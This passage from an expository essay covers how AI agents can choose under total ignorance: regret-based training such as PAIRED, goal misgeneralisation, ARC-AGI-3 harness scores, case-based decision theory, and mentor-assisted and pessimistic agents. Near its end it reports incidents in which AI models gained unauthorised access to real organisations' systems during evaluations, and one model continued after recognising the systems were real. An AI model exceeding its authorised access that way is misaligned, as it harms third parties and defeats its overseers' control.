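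Suppose the antagonist's returns in one maze are 0.9, 0.7 and 0, and the protagonist's are 0.5, 0.1 and 0. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average, or 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If a maze has no path to the goal, both agents and the adversary get 0, so the adversary has no incentive to build impossible mazes. When agents earn more for finishing quickly, the adversary earns most from the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to build harder mazes to earn anything, so the difficulty rises without anyone scheduling it.

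Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has a minimax regret policy if training reaches a Nash equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist jointly do as well as they can against the protagonist. They acknowledge that training several agents together may not converge. The regret estimate also depends on the antagonist's skill. If a maze is solvable but neither the protagonist nor the antagonist has solved it, its estimated regret is zero, the same as for an impossible maze.

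They also prove a result that favours minimax regret when a task has clear success and failure. Suppose every success on the water network has a payoff between 80 and 100, every failure has a payoff between 0 and 30, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. That policy's regret is at most 20 where success is possible and at most 30 where it isn't. A policy that fails in any solvable level has a regret of at least 50 there, so minimax regret rejects it. Maximin may not reject it, because a single unsolvable level can give every policy the same worst payoff, as Burst did in the decision table. Using equal probabilities may not rule it out either, since a policy could make up for failing in one rare level by doing slightly better in many others.

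### The maze experiments of 2020

To compare the three methods, Dennis and colleagues trained agents to find a goal while seeing only the area around them. They trained five agents with each method and gave each agent ten trials in mazes it had never seen. In the two hardest mazes with published percentages, both of them designed by people, the success rates were:

| Unseen maze | PAIRED | Worst-case training | Domain randomisation |
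|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

All three methods did well when the test changed only the number of obstacles, except that worst-case training was significantly worse with 50.

Domain randomisation failed in the hard mazes because scattering blocks at random rarely produces a wall, let alone a corridor. The problem of choosing the states arises again here, because the developers gave every arrangement of blocks the same probability, and very few arrangements look like a maze. If they had given "scattered blocks" and "corridors" equal probability, the agents would have practised in corridors half the time.

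Worst-case training failed because the adversary learned to put the goal out of reach. It also failed with a simulated hopping robot, where the adversary pushed on the joints. Once allowed its full strength, the adversary drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there. The PAIRED adversary had to leave the task possible, and robots trained against it performed better with unfamiliar masses and friction.

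These results favour regret-based training, but they are weaker evidence for minimax regret as a rule. A training method sets an agent's goal and also determines how easily the agent can learn to reach it. PAIRED starts with easy mazes and moves on to harder ones, which would probably help an agent learn whatever the final goal was. An agent that practises only in impossible mazes learns nothing, so its failure doesn't show what a real maximin policy would do. The samples are also small, since 18 per cent is nine successes in 50 trials.

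### When training stops improving

Minimax regret limits the largest regret but doesn't require an agent to reduce smaller ones. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can make the agent stop learning early.

In the water network, the system can't tell Familiar from Reversed, so no policy can bring its largest expected regret below 24. Suppose the developer adds a level called Leak, which the sensors identify at once. The current policy has a regret of 20 in Leak, which practice could reduce to 0. But the program picks the levels with the largest regret, so it keeps choosing Familiar and Reversed, where further practice doesn't help, and the system never practises in Leak.

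This violates the dominance axiom. A policy with no regret in Leak and the same payoffs everywhere else dominates the current one, but minimax regret ranks them equally. Beukman and colleagues propose a stricter goal, which selects only the minimax regret policies that also act sensibly in the remaining levels. It improves on minimax regret much as leximin improves on maximin. In their experiments, ordinary regret-based training stagnated early, while ReMiDi, an algorithm that pursues the stricter goal, kept learning.

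### Later ways of finding high-regret levels

Most later methods do not use an antagonist. Robust prioritised level replay, or PLR⊥, generates random levels, estimates the agent's regret in each, stores the levels with the highest estimates, and trains the agent only on stored levels. ACCEL also makes small changes to stored levels, such as moving a wall, and keeps the new versions if their estimated regret is high. *TRACED* (2025) describes two further variants. CENIE combines regret with a score for how much a level differs from what the agent has already experienced, and ADD uses the agent's regret to guide a diffusion model, the kind of program that generates images, to produce new levels.

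Without an antagonist, these methods need another way to estimate regret, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. A common estimate subtracts the agent's current average return in a level from the highest return it has ever achieved there. This works if the agent has succeeded at least once, even by luck, but if it has always failed, the estimate is zero even when the level is solvable. Another estimate, positive value loss, is high in levels where the agent does better than it predicted.

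*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability instead of regret. Learnability is high for levels that the agent sometimes solves but hasn't mastered. A simple measure of learnability is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the agent solves the level. This is highest when *p* is one half. A solvable level in which the agent always fails has the highest possible regret but a learnability of zero. Training by learnability may therefore produce an agent that learns faster, but it no longer follows the minimax regret rule.

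According to *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), storing random levels is enough in small environments, but difficult levels are harder to sample and identify in large ones. The paper therefore returns to PAIRED's approach of training a program to generate levels.

### Pursuing the wrong goal

An agent can act skilfully in an unfamiliar environment and still pursue the wrong goal. For example, if a simulated mouse is rewarded for finding cheese, and the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner during training, the mouse may learn to go to that corner and keep going there when the cheese is elsewhere. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines which training methods prevent it.

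In their terms, a level distinguishes the two goals if pursuing the wrong one can lose reward. Suppose finding the cheese is worth 1, and one training level in a hundred distinguishes the goals because its cheese is outside the corner. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.99. Training seldom finds the perfect policy, so if it stops within 0.01 of the optimum, it may produce this mouse. If the cheese is never in the corner after deployment, the mouse scores 0.

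Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this in general for training that maximises average return. Let *α* be the share of distinguishing levels in training and *ε* the distance from the optimum at which training may stop. If *α* is no larger than *ε*, at least one policy within *ε* of the optimum pursues the wrong goal wherever it can. Its shortfall in deployment is more than *β* × *C*, where *β* is the share of distinguishing levels in deployment and *C* is a loss that pursuing the wrong goal can exceed in each of those levels. Training could therefore end with such a policy, though the theorem does not prove that it will.

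Regret-based training has a stronger guarantee. The mouse that always goes to the corner has a regret of 1 in every level where the cheese is elsewhere, however rare those levels are. A policy that observes the whole level can in principle have zero regret in every level, so any such policy within *ε* of the minimax regret has a regret of at most *ε* in each one. Its average shortfall in deployment is at most *ε*, however common each level is. If the agent sees only part of the level, the bound is looser because some regret may be unavoidable, as it was in Familiar and Reversed.

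The experiments used three sets of simulated mazes. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner. In the second, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the mouse may learn to look for the dish instead. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and only opening chests earns a reward. Most training levels have three keys and ten chests, so keys are scarce. The test levels have ten keys and three chests, so a mouse that has learned to value keys wastes time collecting more than it needs.

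The experimenters varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then tested the agents on distinguishing levels alone. Domain randomisation needed a share of about 10 per cent to succeed in the corner and key mazes, and about 1 per cent in the dish mazes. In the corner mazes, every regret-based method succeeded at 1 per cent, and some at lower shares. The best method was ACCEL with a separate program that calculated the highest possible return exactly. It was robust in all three sets of mazes at every positive share tested.

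However, developers can rarely calculate the highest return exactly. In the key mazes, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation when it had to estimate that return from the agent's own best result. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom got a high return there by luck. The program therefore underestimated the agent's regret in those levels and stored the wrong levels. Minimax regret is in theory the safer rule, but here the program was minimising an inaccurate estimate of regret.

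The experiment illustrates Milnor's condition that duplicating a column shouldn't change the choice. Minimax regret meets this condition, so it treats one level with the cheese in the corner the same as 99,999 of them. Under domain randomisation, the many corner levels outweigh the rare level with the cheese elsewhere. A developer who knew in advance that the cheese's position mattered could sample both kinds of level equally, and domain randomisation would probably work. Regret-based training doesn't need that knowledge, but it needs a correct reward in the rare levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that real reward functions may be wrong in such cases.

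They also show that worst-case training can lead to the wrong goal if even the best policy gets a low return in some levels. The adversary can concentrate on those levels, leaving the mouse little practice in the ones where the two goals conflict.

### Walking robots

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes policies from regret-based training as more robust. The benchmark *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (October 2026) reports more mixed results. It compares training methods on five simulated four-legged robots, each with four sets of test levels, and lists the leading group of methods for each of the 20 combinations.

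Neither uniform sampling nor the regret-based method PLR⊥ was ever in the leading group, but PLR⊥ beat uniform sampling on two of the five robots. On one set of random levels, PLR⊥ scored 45.9 per cent on Go1 and 33.5 per cent on Barkour, compared with 34.9 and 20.9 per cent for uniform sampling. It brought no improvement on the other three robots. A version of PAIRED that stores and edits levels as ACCEL does was in the leading group for held-out levels on two robots.

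The most successful method was a terrain curriculum, which moves a robot to harder ground once it has walked far enough. It was in the leading group in 13 of the 20 cases, including all four on Go1 and all four on Barkour, but none on Spot. It follows none of the rules for total ignorance, because its designers decided in advance what counts as harder ground. Random sampling also did much better when the developers changed the distribution it drew from. One variant favoured easy levels and led on random levels for three robots, but never on held-out levels. Another mixed the distributions and led in all four cases on one robot.

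So some of the advantage of regret-based methods over uniform sampling may come from starting with easier levels, which a developer can arrange without estimating regret. This is consistent with the results on goal misgeneralisation, because a walking robot mainly has to become more capable, and easy early practice helps with that. The mouse was already capable and needed to meet the rare levels that would correct its goal. The benchmark covers only one type of learning agent and one training budget, so another budget could produce a different ranking.

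### Choosing by observed success

The three training methods fix a policy before the agent enters a new environment. Meta-induction would instead keep several policies and shift towards whichever succeeds there. Suppose a developer put one agent from each method in the Labyrinth, with success rates of 40, 10 and 0 per cent, and let a program choose which of them makes each attempt. Choosing at random would succeed about 17 per cent of the time. Exp3, the bandit algorithm from the section on meta-induction, would guarantee an expected success rate of at least 25 per cent over 1,000 attempts, but would guarantee no minimum over 100.

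Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a partly similar recent test, in which the company Artificial Analysis had nine language models write code to control a simulated humanoid robot. Each model got five practice runs per task, in which it could try strategies and save instructions for itself, and then faced scenes with different layouts and lighting. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest mean score, 71.0 out of 100, and completed 61 of its 100 scored attempts, but no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

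The models could use their own record to decide what to do next, as in meta-induction. But they developed their strategies as they went, and nobody measured how each saved strategy would have done on its own, so the scores don't show how much the models gained by selecting strategies that had worked.

### ARC-AGI-3

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained small agents for a single task. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, measures how general-purpose models cope with environments they have never seen. It consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the model has to explore, work out how the game behaves, infer the goal, and plan a way to reach it. People have solved all the games.

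The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains how the benchmark compares a model with the second-best of ten people playing each game for the first time. To score a completed level, the benchmark divides the person's number of actions by the model's and squares the result, with a maximum of 100 per cent. If the person needed 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25 per cent, and one that needs 100 scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. Only actions in the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

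At the launch, every leading model scored below 1 per cent. By the end of the year, several were close to the maximum, although their scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The standard harness lets a model keep notes that it chooses to write down. A provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. The scores for four models are:

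| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize. The standard scores for the other three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results the foundation released in December. ARC Prize's list gives 97.72 per cent for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness. This is presumably an adapter score, since it is well above the standard one.

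Settings made a similar difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when the harness kept its reasoning and compressed its history, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Reasoning effort mattered less. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

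This is plausible, because an agent in a new environment has no evidence except what it gathers there. If the harness discards the agent's conclusions after each move, the agent has to work them out again from whatever notes remain. An adapter could still make the test unfair. François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, accepts general settings that every customer can use but rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the games, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Such knowledge can greatly affect scores. With a harness written by people for one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on that game and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one.

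The scores show that, given suitable software, the best models can now learn the rules of an unfamiliar game about as efficiently as a capable person. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. The scores don't show which decision rule the models follow, or whether they would choose well before they had learned anything. The games are bounded and deterministic, a caveat that Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, attributes to ARC Prize itself. In a deterministic game, one trial is enough to learn what a move does in a given situation, but it would take many trials to learn the behaviour of a valve that sticks one time in twenty.

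Failure in these games is also harmless. A bad move uses up one action and the attempt continues, so trying things out is nearly always worthwhile. Suppose two systems each need ten commands to discover that the water controls are reversed, but one causes a small drop in pressure and the other bursts a main. Both would get the same score. In a separate experiment with the humanoid robot, Artificial Analysis told the models that a dish was fragile, and Laurente-Ticong reports that seven of them, including the overall leader, broke it at least once.

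### Levels that the designers could not generate

All of these tests use environments that people designed or wrote programs to generate. The Labyrinth and the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 are new to the agent but not to their designers. Success in them is therefore evidence of how the agent performs on levels it hasn't seen, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform in states that nobody listed.

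In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments, when the training levels never had the cheese outside the corner, PLR⊥ had no such level to store. Neither did ACCEL if its edits could not move the cheese out of the corner. When the researchers allowed edits that could move it out, ACCEL was able to prevent goal misgeneralisation even though none of the original levels distinguished the goals. The guarantee for minimax regret likewise covers only the levels that the adversary can produce.

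Suppose the water system's simulator has a setting for how strongly the controls respond, which ranges from half to twice the normal response. Whether the developer samples this range uniformly, searches it for the worst case or searches it for the largest regret, the system will never practise with controls that run backwards. All three methods can produce reversed controls if the range also includes negative values, but an engineer would have to think of including them before training starts.

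## First choices that cannot be repeated or undone

If nobody thought of reversed controls before training, the water system will first encounter them on the live network. Meta-induction could still find the best option there if the system gets further rounds, observes the results of its choices, and survives the bad ones. A first choice with permanent effects may meet none of these conditions.

With only one round, the system cannot make up for a bad start, and the limit on the regret rate guarantees nothing for the first three rounds anyway. Even a system that keeps running may not learn the true state. Hold has a payoff of 40 in every column of the table, so a system that holds learns nothing about the controls from its payoff. Reuse would reveal the true state, because its three payoffs differ, but if that state is Reversed, Reuse wrecks the network.

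The need to survive mistakes is easy to overlook, because a disaster that hasn't happened yet doesn't appear in the record. Suppose one policy earns 90 points per round but has a 1 per cent chance in each round of ending the water supply for good, while another earns 60 points with no such risk. Until the disaster occurs, the first policy has the better average, so meta-induction favours it. But it has only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding the disaster for 100 rounds, and its expected total over those rounds is about 5,650 points, compared with 6,000 for the safe policy.

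Whether a choice is the first of its kind also depends on who is choosing. A town with one network may face reversed controls only once. If a company runs a hundred networks and the controls fail on different days, it can try Probe in the first network and use the result in the others, so only its first choice lacks a precedent. A system with no record of its own may therefore be able to use results from other systems.

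### Scoring options by similar cases

Case-based decision theory is a formal account of how to choose from a borrowed or remembered record. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1992), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, use neither states nor probabilities as starting points. The chooser remembers past cases, each consisting of a problem, the option somebody chose, and the result. Facing a new problem *p*, the chooser gives option *a* the score

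*U*(*a*) = Σ *s*(*p*, *q*) × *u*(*r*),

where the sum runs over all remembered cases in which somebody chose *a*. In each case, *q* is the old problem, *s*(*p*, *q*) is its similarity to the new one, *r* is the result, and *u*(*r*) measures how good the result was. The chooser takes the option with the highest score.

The zero point of *u* represents an aspiration level, a result that the chooser would find just good enough. An untried option has no cases to add up, so it scores 0. The chooser therefore tends to repeat an option that gave satisfactory results in similar problems, and turns to untried options when the familiar ones have given unsatisfactory results.

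Suppose the water system has an aspiration level of 50 and remembers four earlier faults:

| Earlier fault | Option used | Payoff | Payoff minus 50 | Similarity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut | Reuse | 100 | 50 | 0.6 | 30 |
| Stuck valve | Reuse | 20 | −30 | 0.3 | −9 |
| Pump failure | Probe | 65 | 15 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Storm damage | Hold | 40 | −10 | 0.4 | −4 |

Reuse scores 21, Probe 7.5, Invert 0 and Hold −4, so the system runs the recovery procedure. Invert, which nobody has ever run, ranks above Hold.

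Gilboa and Schmeidler point out that the theory evaluates any two options on entirely separate sets of cases. A decision table compares options within the same state, but here Reuse is scored on a power cut and a stuck valve, and Hold is scored on a storm. If operators hold only in the worst faults, those faults will give Hold a poor record even if holding was not a mistake.

If the new fault has zero similarity to every earlier one, all the scores are 0, and the theory gives no reason to prefer any option. If every similarity in the table were instead a thousandth of its present value, every score would shrink by the same factor and Reuse would still score highest. Strangely, then, the theory makes the same recommendation from very remote precedents as from close ones, and stops making one only when every similarity reaches zero. A designer could require a minimum total similarity before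 the system relies on its record, but the formula gives no guidance on what that minimum should be.

A system can find more precedents by comparing options as well as problems. Gilboa and Schmeidler later defined similarity between pairs of a problem and an option. In their example, driving on the left in New York is much like driving on the right in London, since both are on the wrong side. Similarly, running inverted commands on reversed controls is like running ordinary commands on normal ones, so the good record of Reuse could count in favor of Invert. But the system can make this comparison only if it knows that the controls are reversed.

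*Theories and Cases in Decisions under Uncertainty* (Gilboa, Minardi and Samuelson, 2020) combines similarity to past cases with theories about what generates the data. A hydraulic model of the network could then help in choosing a response to a fault unlike any on record, if the model allows for faults of that kind.

It remains unclear where a machine should get its measure of similarity. Gilboa and Schmeidler show that one can derive it from a chooser's preferences. That works for a person whose choices already show which problems they treat as alike. A new machine has no such preferences until a designer gives it some, and to do that, the designer needs to know which similarities matter.

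### Earlier first encounters

The new fault resembles some earlier ones in that they were also new when they occurred. The essay *Probability and radical uncertainty* raises the possibility of this kind of resemblance through a thought experiment about gambling machines. After several boxes that either double a coin or keep it, the player gets a sealed black box with strange carvings. It might pay out, play music, sprout legs or do something nobody would think of, so the player can't feasibly list everything it could do.

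In the discussion below the essay, several readers propose adding a catch-all entry, "none of the above", to any list the player draws up. They would base its probability on how often their earlier lists had missed the true answer, especially on problems that were new to them. One reader adds that each new entry the player has to add is evidence of an environment full of surprises, and should slightly raise the probability of further surprises. Under the principle of insufficient reason, each new entry instead lowers the probability of the catch-all.

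Another reader thinks the player needs to know only whether putting in a coin would do more good than harm, and can judge this without guessing what the box will do. The water system could apply this idea by scoring decision rules instead of states. For each earlier first encounter, an engineer works out what each rule would have chosen with the information available at the time, and how well that choice would have turned out. This gives each candidate rule a track record, including maximin, equal probabilities, and habit, which always runs the procedure that has worked best before.

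Suppose the company's networks have had twelve first encounters, with these average payoffs:

| Earlier first encounters | Number | Maximin | Equal probabilities | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls responded normally | 8 | 40 | 65 | 80 |
| Controls responded abnormally | 4 | 40 | 35 | 10 |
| All | 12 | 40 | 55 | 56.7 |

Habit has the best record across all twelve encounters, but maximin has the best record in the four where the controls responded abnormally. The system should therefore follow habit if it counts all twelve as similar to the present fault, and maximin if it counts only those four. Choosing which encounters to compare raises the same problem as choosing which columns to list, because the system would need to know how the controls are responding now, which is what it is trying to find out.

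Even when people agree on which past first encounters to use as a guide, those encounters may be a poor guide to the next one. Common kinds of fault tend to appear early, so most past first encounters will have been with fairly common kinds. The next new kind is likely to be rarer, and a treatment that suits common faults may not suit rare ones.

A record can also leave out the cases that matter most. Suppose habit causes a disaster in one first encounter out of ten, and a disaster shuts a network down and removes it from the records. After ten first encounters each, about 35 per cent of the networks would still be running, all with a perfect record of relying on habit. The company can correct this by keeping the records of the networks that failed. A single system that judges only by its own past can't, because a disaster would have shut it down.

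### How often something new turns up

A record of known kinds of fault can help predict how often new kinds will occur. In *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, Good (1953) studies a random sample of animals from many species, using a method he credits partly to Alan Turing. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next animal belongs to an unseen species is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of animals in the sample.

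If a water company has recorded 200 faults, and 10 of them were of kinds that occurred only once, the estimated chance that the next fault will be of a new kind is 10/200, or 5 per cent. This is the share of recorded faults whose kind does not appear among the other 199.

Any probability given to unseen kinds must be taken from the kinds already seen. If *n*ᵣ is the number of kinds seen exactly *r* times, the Good–Turing method treats each of them as if it had occurred (*r* + 1) × *n*ᵣ₊₁/*n*ᵣ times. Suppose that, among 200 faults, ten kinds occurred once and four occurred twice. Each kind that occurred once then counts as 2 × 4/10 = 0.8 occurrences, which lowers its estimated share of faults from 0.5 to 0.4 per cent.

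Eichberger and Guerdjikova take the weight of unobserved circumstances from the decision-maker's preferences. The Good–Turing estimate is an alternative, but only if the recorded faults are a random sample from a source that stays the same. If a supplier changes the software in every valve, the old record is of little use for predicting how many new kinds of fault will follow. The estimate also depends on how faults are classified. An engineer who classified them by exact time and location would find all 200 unique and get an estimate of 100 per cent.

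With a suitable classification, the estimate is useful for planning. At 5 per cent per fault, the chance that at least one of the next 20 faults will be new is about 64 per cent, so the company has good reason to keep an operator on call. But after a new fault has occurred, the estimate doesn't help the system choose between Hold, Reuse and Probe, because it only concerns how often new faults occur.

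### Asking for help

Several researchers have designed agents that hand such choices to someone else. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces a long series of situations and must avoid irreparable mistakes. In each round, the agent can act or ask a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff in a round is the probability of getting through it without a catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. The agent never sees these payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers.

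The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the payoffs. If an agent has a 99.9 per cent chance of getting through each round, its chance of getting through 1,000 is only 37 per cent. An ordinary regret guarantee, which requires only that the average risk per round shrink, is therefore too weak. Plaut and colleagues require the total shortfall, meaning the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's, to approach zero as the number of rounds grows. They also require the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero.

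The agent can ask fewer questions only if an answer in one situation is useful in others. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalisation, which means that if the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, the risk of catastrophe changes by at most a constant *L* times the distance between the two situations. For example, if *L* is 0.1 and two sets of sensor readings are 0.02 apart, reusing the answer adds at most 0.2 percentage points to the risk.

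Their first theorem shows that, in the worst case, any agent whose share of questions falls to zero becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the long run, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, each with its own safe action, so an answer in one region gives no information about the others. Suppose the agent asks 1,000 questions over a million rounds, there are 10,000 regions, the situations are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and *L* is 1. At least 9,000 regions never get a question, so the agent has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess adds 0.0025 percentage points to the risk on average. After some 450,000 wrong guesses, the agent's chance of having avoided catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

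The positive theorem excludes worlds this irregular by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn by ordinary methods if mistakes were harmless. The algorithm gives exponential weights to the policies in that class, much as meta-induction does with its candidate methods, and updates them when the mentor answers. Before taking an action, it finds the most similar situation in which the mentor chose that same action. If that situation differs too much from the current one, it queries the mentor. The weights keep the number of wrong actions small, and the queries limit the harm each one can do. Together they bring both the total shortfall and the share of rounds with a query to zero as the number of rounds grows.

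Without local generalisation, this fails even for a policy that is easy to learn. If every action other than the mentor's is fatal, the agent must avoid every mistake, and Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible with so few questions.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that must also earn a high reward, and whose actions can permanently change which situations it will face. The paper illustrates the difficulty with a problem called Heaven or Hell, in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. The agent can't ignore an untried action, because it may lead to Heaven, but it can't risk trying it either.

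Some earlier work avoids this problem by defining regret relative only to what was still possible after the agent's mistake. Under that definition, an agent in Hell has no regret, because every action there is equally bad. The same weakness let a meta-inductive system settle on Hold when running Reuse throughout would have yielded far more. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place and makes their own choices. If the agent enters Hell while the mentor enters Heaven, the agent has a large regret from then on.

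Under assumptions like those of the 2024 paper, they prove that the agent's average shortfall per round and the share of rounds in which it asks the mentor a question both approach zero. They split the shortfall into the part from ending up in worse situations than the mentor and the part from choosing worse actions in those situations, then use local generalisation to limit both.

But progress can be extremely slow. If a situation is described by *n* numbers, the guaranteed upper bound on the shortfall per round shrinks roughly as 1/*T*^(1/(2*n* + 2)) over *T* rounds. Halving that bound takes 16 times as many rounds with one sensor reading and about four million times as many with ten. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that giving the agent some data in advance could improve the bounds considerably.

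At the start, this agent has no earlier answers to compare with, so it always asks its mentor, who makes the first choice. The theory measures the agent's regret only against the mentor's choices. If the mentor has never seen reversed controls and would run the recovery procedure, an agent that copies the mentor will wreck the network and still have zero regret.

The agent also has to recognise that it needs help. Plaut and colleagues assume that it can measure distances between situations perfectly, which is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. They describe building such a detector as a major open problem. A detector might miss a small but important difference, or the agent might have false information about where it is.

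Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how three of the company's models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they could reach the internet. By its account, the models at first took the real systems to be part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, but continued each time. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet, concluded that it was in a simulation, and never revisited that conclusion. An internal research model concluded later in its run that its target was real, and stopped. Anthropic cautions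 that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison. An agent that asks for help only when a situation seems unfamiliar would probably not have asked at the start of these runs.

### Assuming the worst about what has never happened

An agent can also treat the absence of a precedent as a reason for caution. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that has many models of the world and updates their probabilities as evidence comes in. The agent selects models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a threshold *β*. It then applies maximin to only those models, choosing the policy whose lowest expected reward across them is highest.

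Suppose the water system gives Familiar a probability of 90 per cent, Shifted 7 per cent and Reversed 3 per cent. Its choice depends on *β*:

| *β* | Models considered | Worst payoff of Hold | Worst payoff of Reuse | Worst payoff of Probe | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Familiar | 40 | 100 | 65 | Reuse |
| 0.95 | Familiar, Shifted | 40 | 60 | 65 | Probe |
| 0.98 | All three | 40 | 0 | 20 | Hold |

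This agent has a mentor too. It regularly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. If the estimate exceeds the agent's own guaranteed reward by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor act. It also lets the mentor act whenever every policy has a worst case of zero, since plain maximin would rank them all equally.

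Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem covers any event that has never happened, even one the designers never thought of, as long as a program can detect it within certain limits on time and memory. If *β* is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause such an event, although the mentor might.

The proof relies on the agent's collection including, for any such event *E*, a model that is identical to the true one until *E* happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Until *E* happens, any evidence against this model counts equally against the true one. If *β* is high enough, the agent keeps considering the model, so any policy that immediately causes *E* has a worst case of zero. The agent then either chooses another policy or defers to the mentor.

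This model resembles the Goodman methods, which meta-induction could not reject based on their track record. Cohen and Hutter's agent doesn't need to reject the model, and becomes cautious because it treats the model as possibly true.

The agent may need to be very pessimistic. Let *w* be the initial probability of the true model, and let *c* be the ratio of the disaster model's initial probability to *w*. The chance that the agent ever causes *E* for the first time by its own choice is at most (1 − *β*)/(*c* × *w*). With *w* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.01, a *β* of 0.99999 limits this chance to 1 per cent, but a *β* of 0.999 gives no guarantee. Letting the mentor make all the choices at first could help, because the evidence may raise the probability of the true model before the agent acts on its own.

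Despite its pessimism, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers approaches zero. It can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.

These results require the true world to be among the agent's models, the assumption Appel and Kosoy find unrealistic. The calculations are also impossible to carry out in general. Cohen and Hutter prove only what happens in the long run, without saying how long it takes. They explain that regret bounds are impossible in environments this general because they can contain traps that no agent could know about in advance.

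The agent also avoids new things that are harmless or even useful. If the only way to fix reversed controls is Invert, which nobody has ever run, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not run it before the mentor does. The theorem also does not cover repeats of a disaster that has already happened once, although the agent may have learned from the first occurrence that the disaster is bad.

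### When holding still does harm

The water system can't reach an operator in time, so it can't use the mentor that both designs depend on. According to the review by Plaut and colleagues, a guarantee without a mentor requires either that every error be recoverable or that the agent start with knowledge of what is safe. They leave cautious learning without a mentor as an open problem. They mention the idea of learning from bad experiences that fall short of catastrophe, as someone may become more careful about food after serious food poisoning.

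Designers often make up for missing knowledge by having the system do nothing when in doubt. Hold is this default in the water network, but it is safe there only because its value is 40 in every column of the table. Neither Plaut and colleagues' agent nor Cohen and Hutter's gives inaction any special status. Doing nothing is also an action, as untried in a new situation as any other, and in Heaven or Hell it could be the one that leads to Hell.

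Suppose the town's reservoir will run dry in six hours if the pumps stay at their present setting. Holding is then worth 60 if an operator arrives before that and 0 if not. The worst payoffs are now 0 for Hold, 0 for Reuse and 20 for Probe, so even under maximin the system should act. A system that gives the three original states equal probabilities expects 53.3 from Reuse, so it should wait only if the chance that the operator arrives in time is above about 89 per cent. The value of holding now depends on how long the operator takes to arrive, and the company may have good data on that even if the fault is entirely new.

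"Do nothing" can also mean different things. For a moving car, it could mean keeping the same speed or stopping. Stopping is usually safe in a car park, but not on a level crossing. A surgical robot that freezes halfway through an operation may leave the patient worse off than if it had never started. At a plant that has run continuously for years, shutting down may be the unprecedented event, so a designer who wants to follow precedent might have to keep the plant running.

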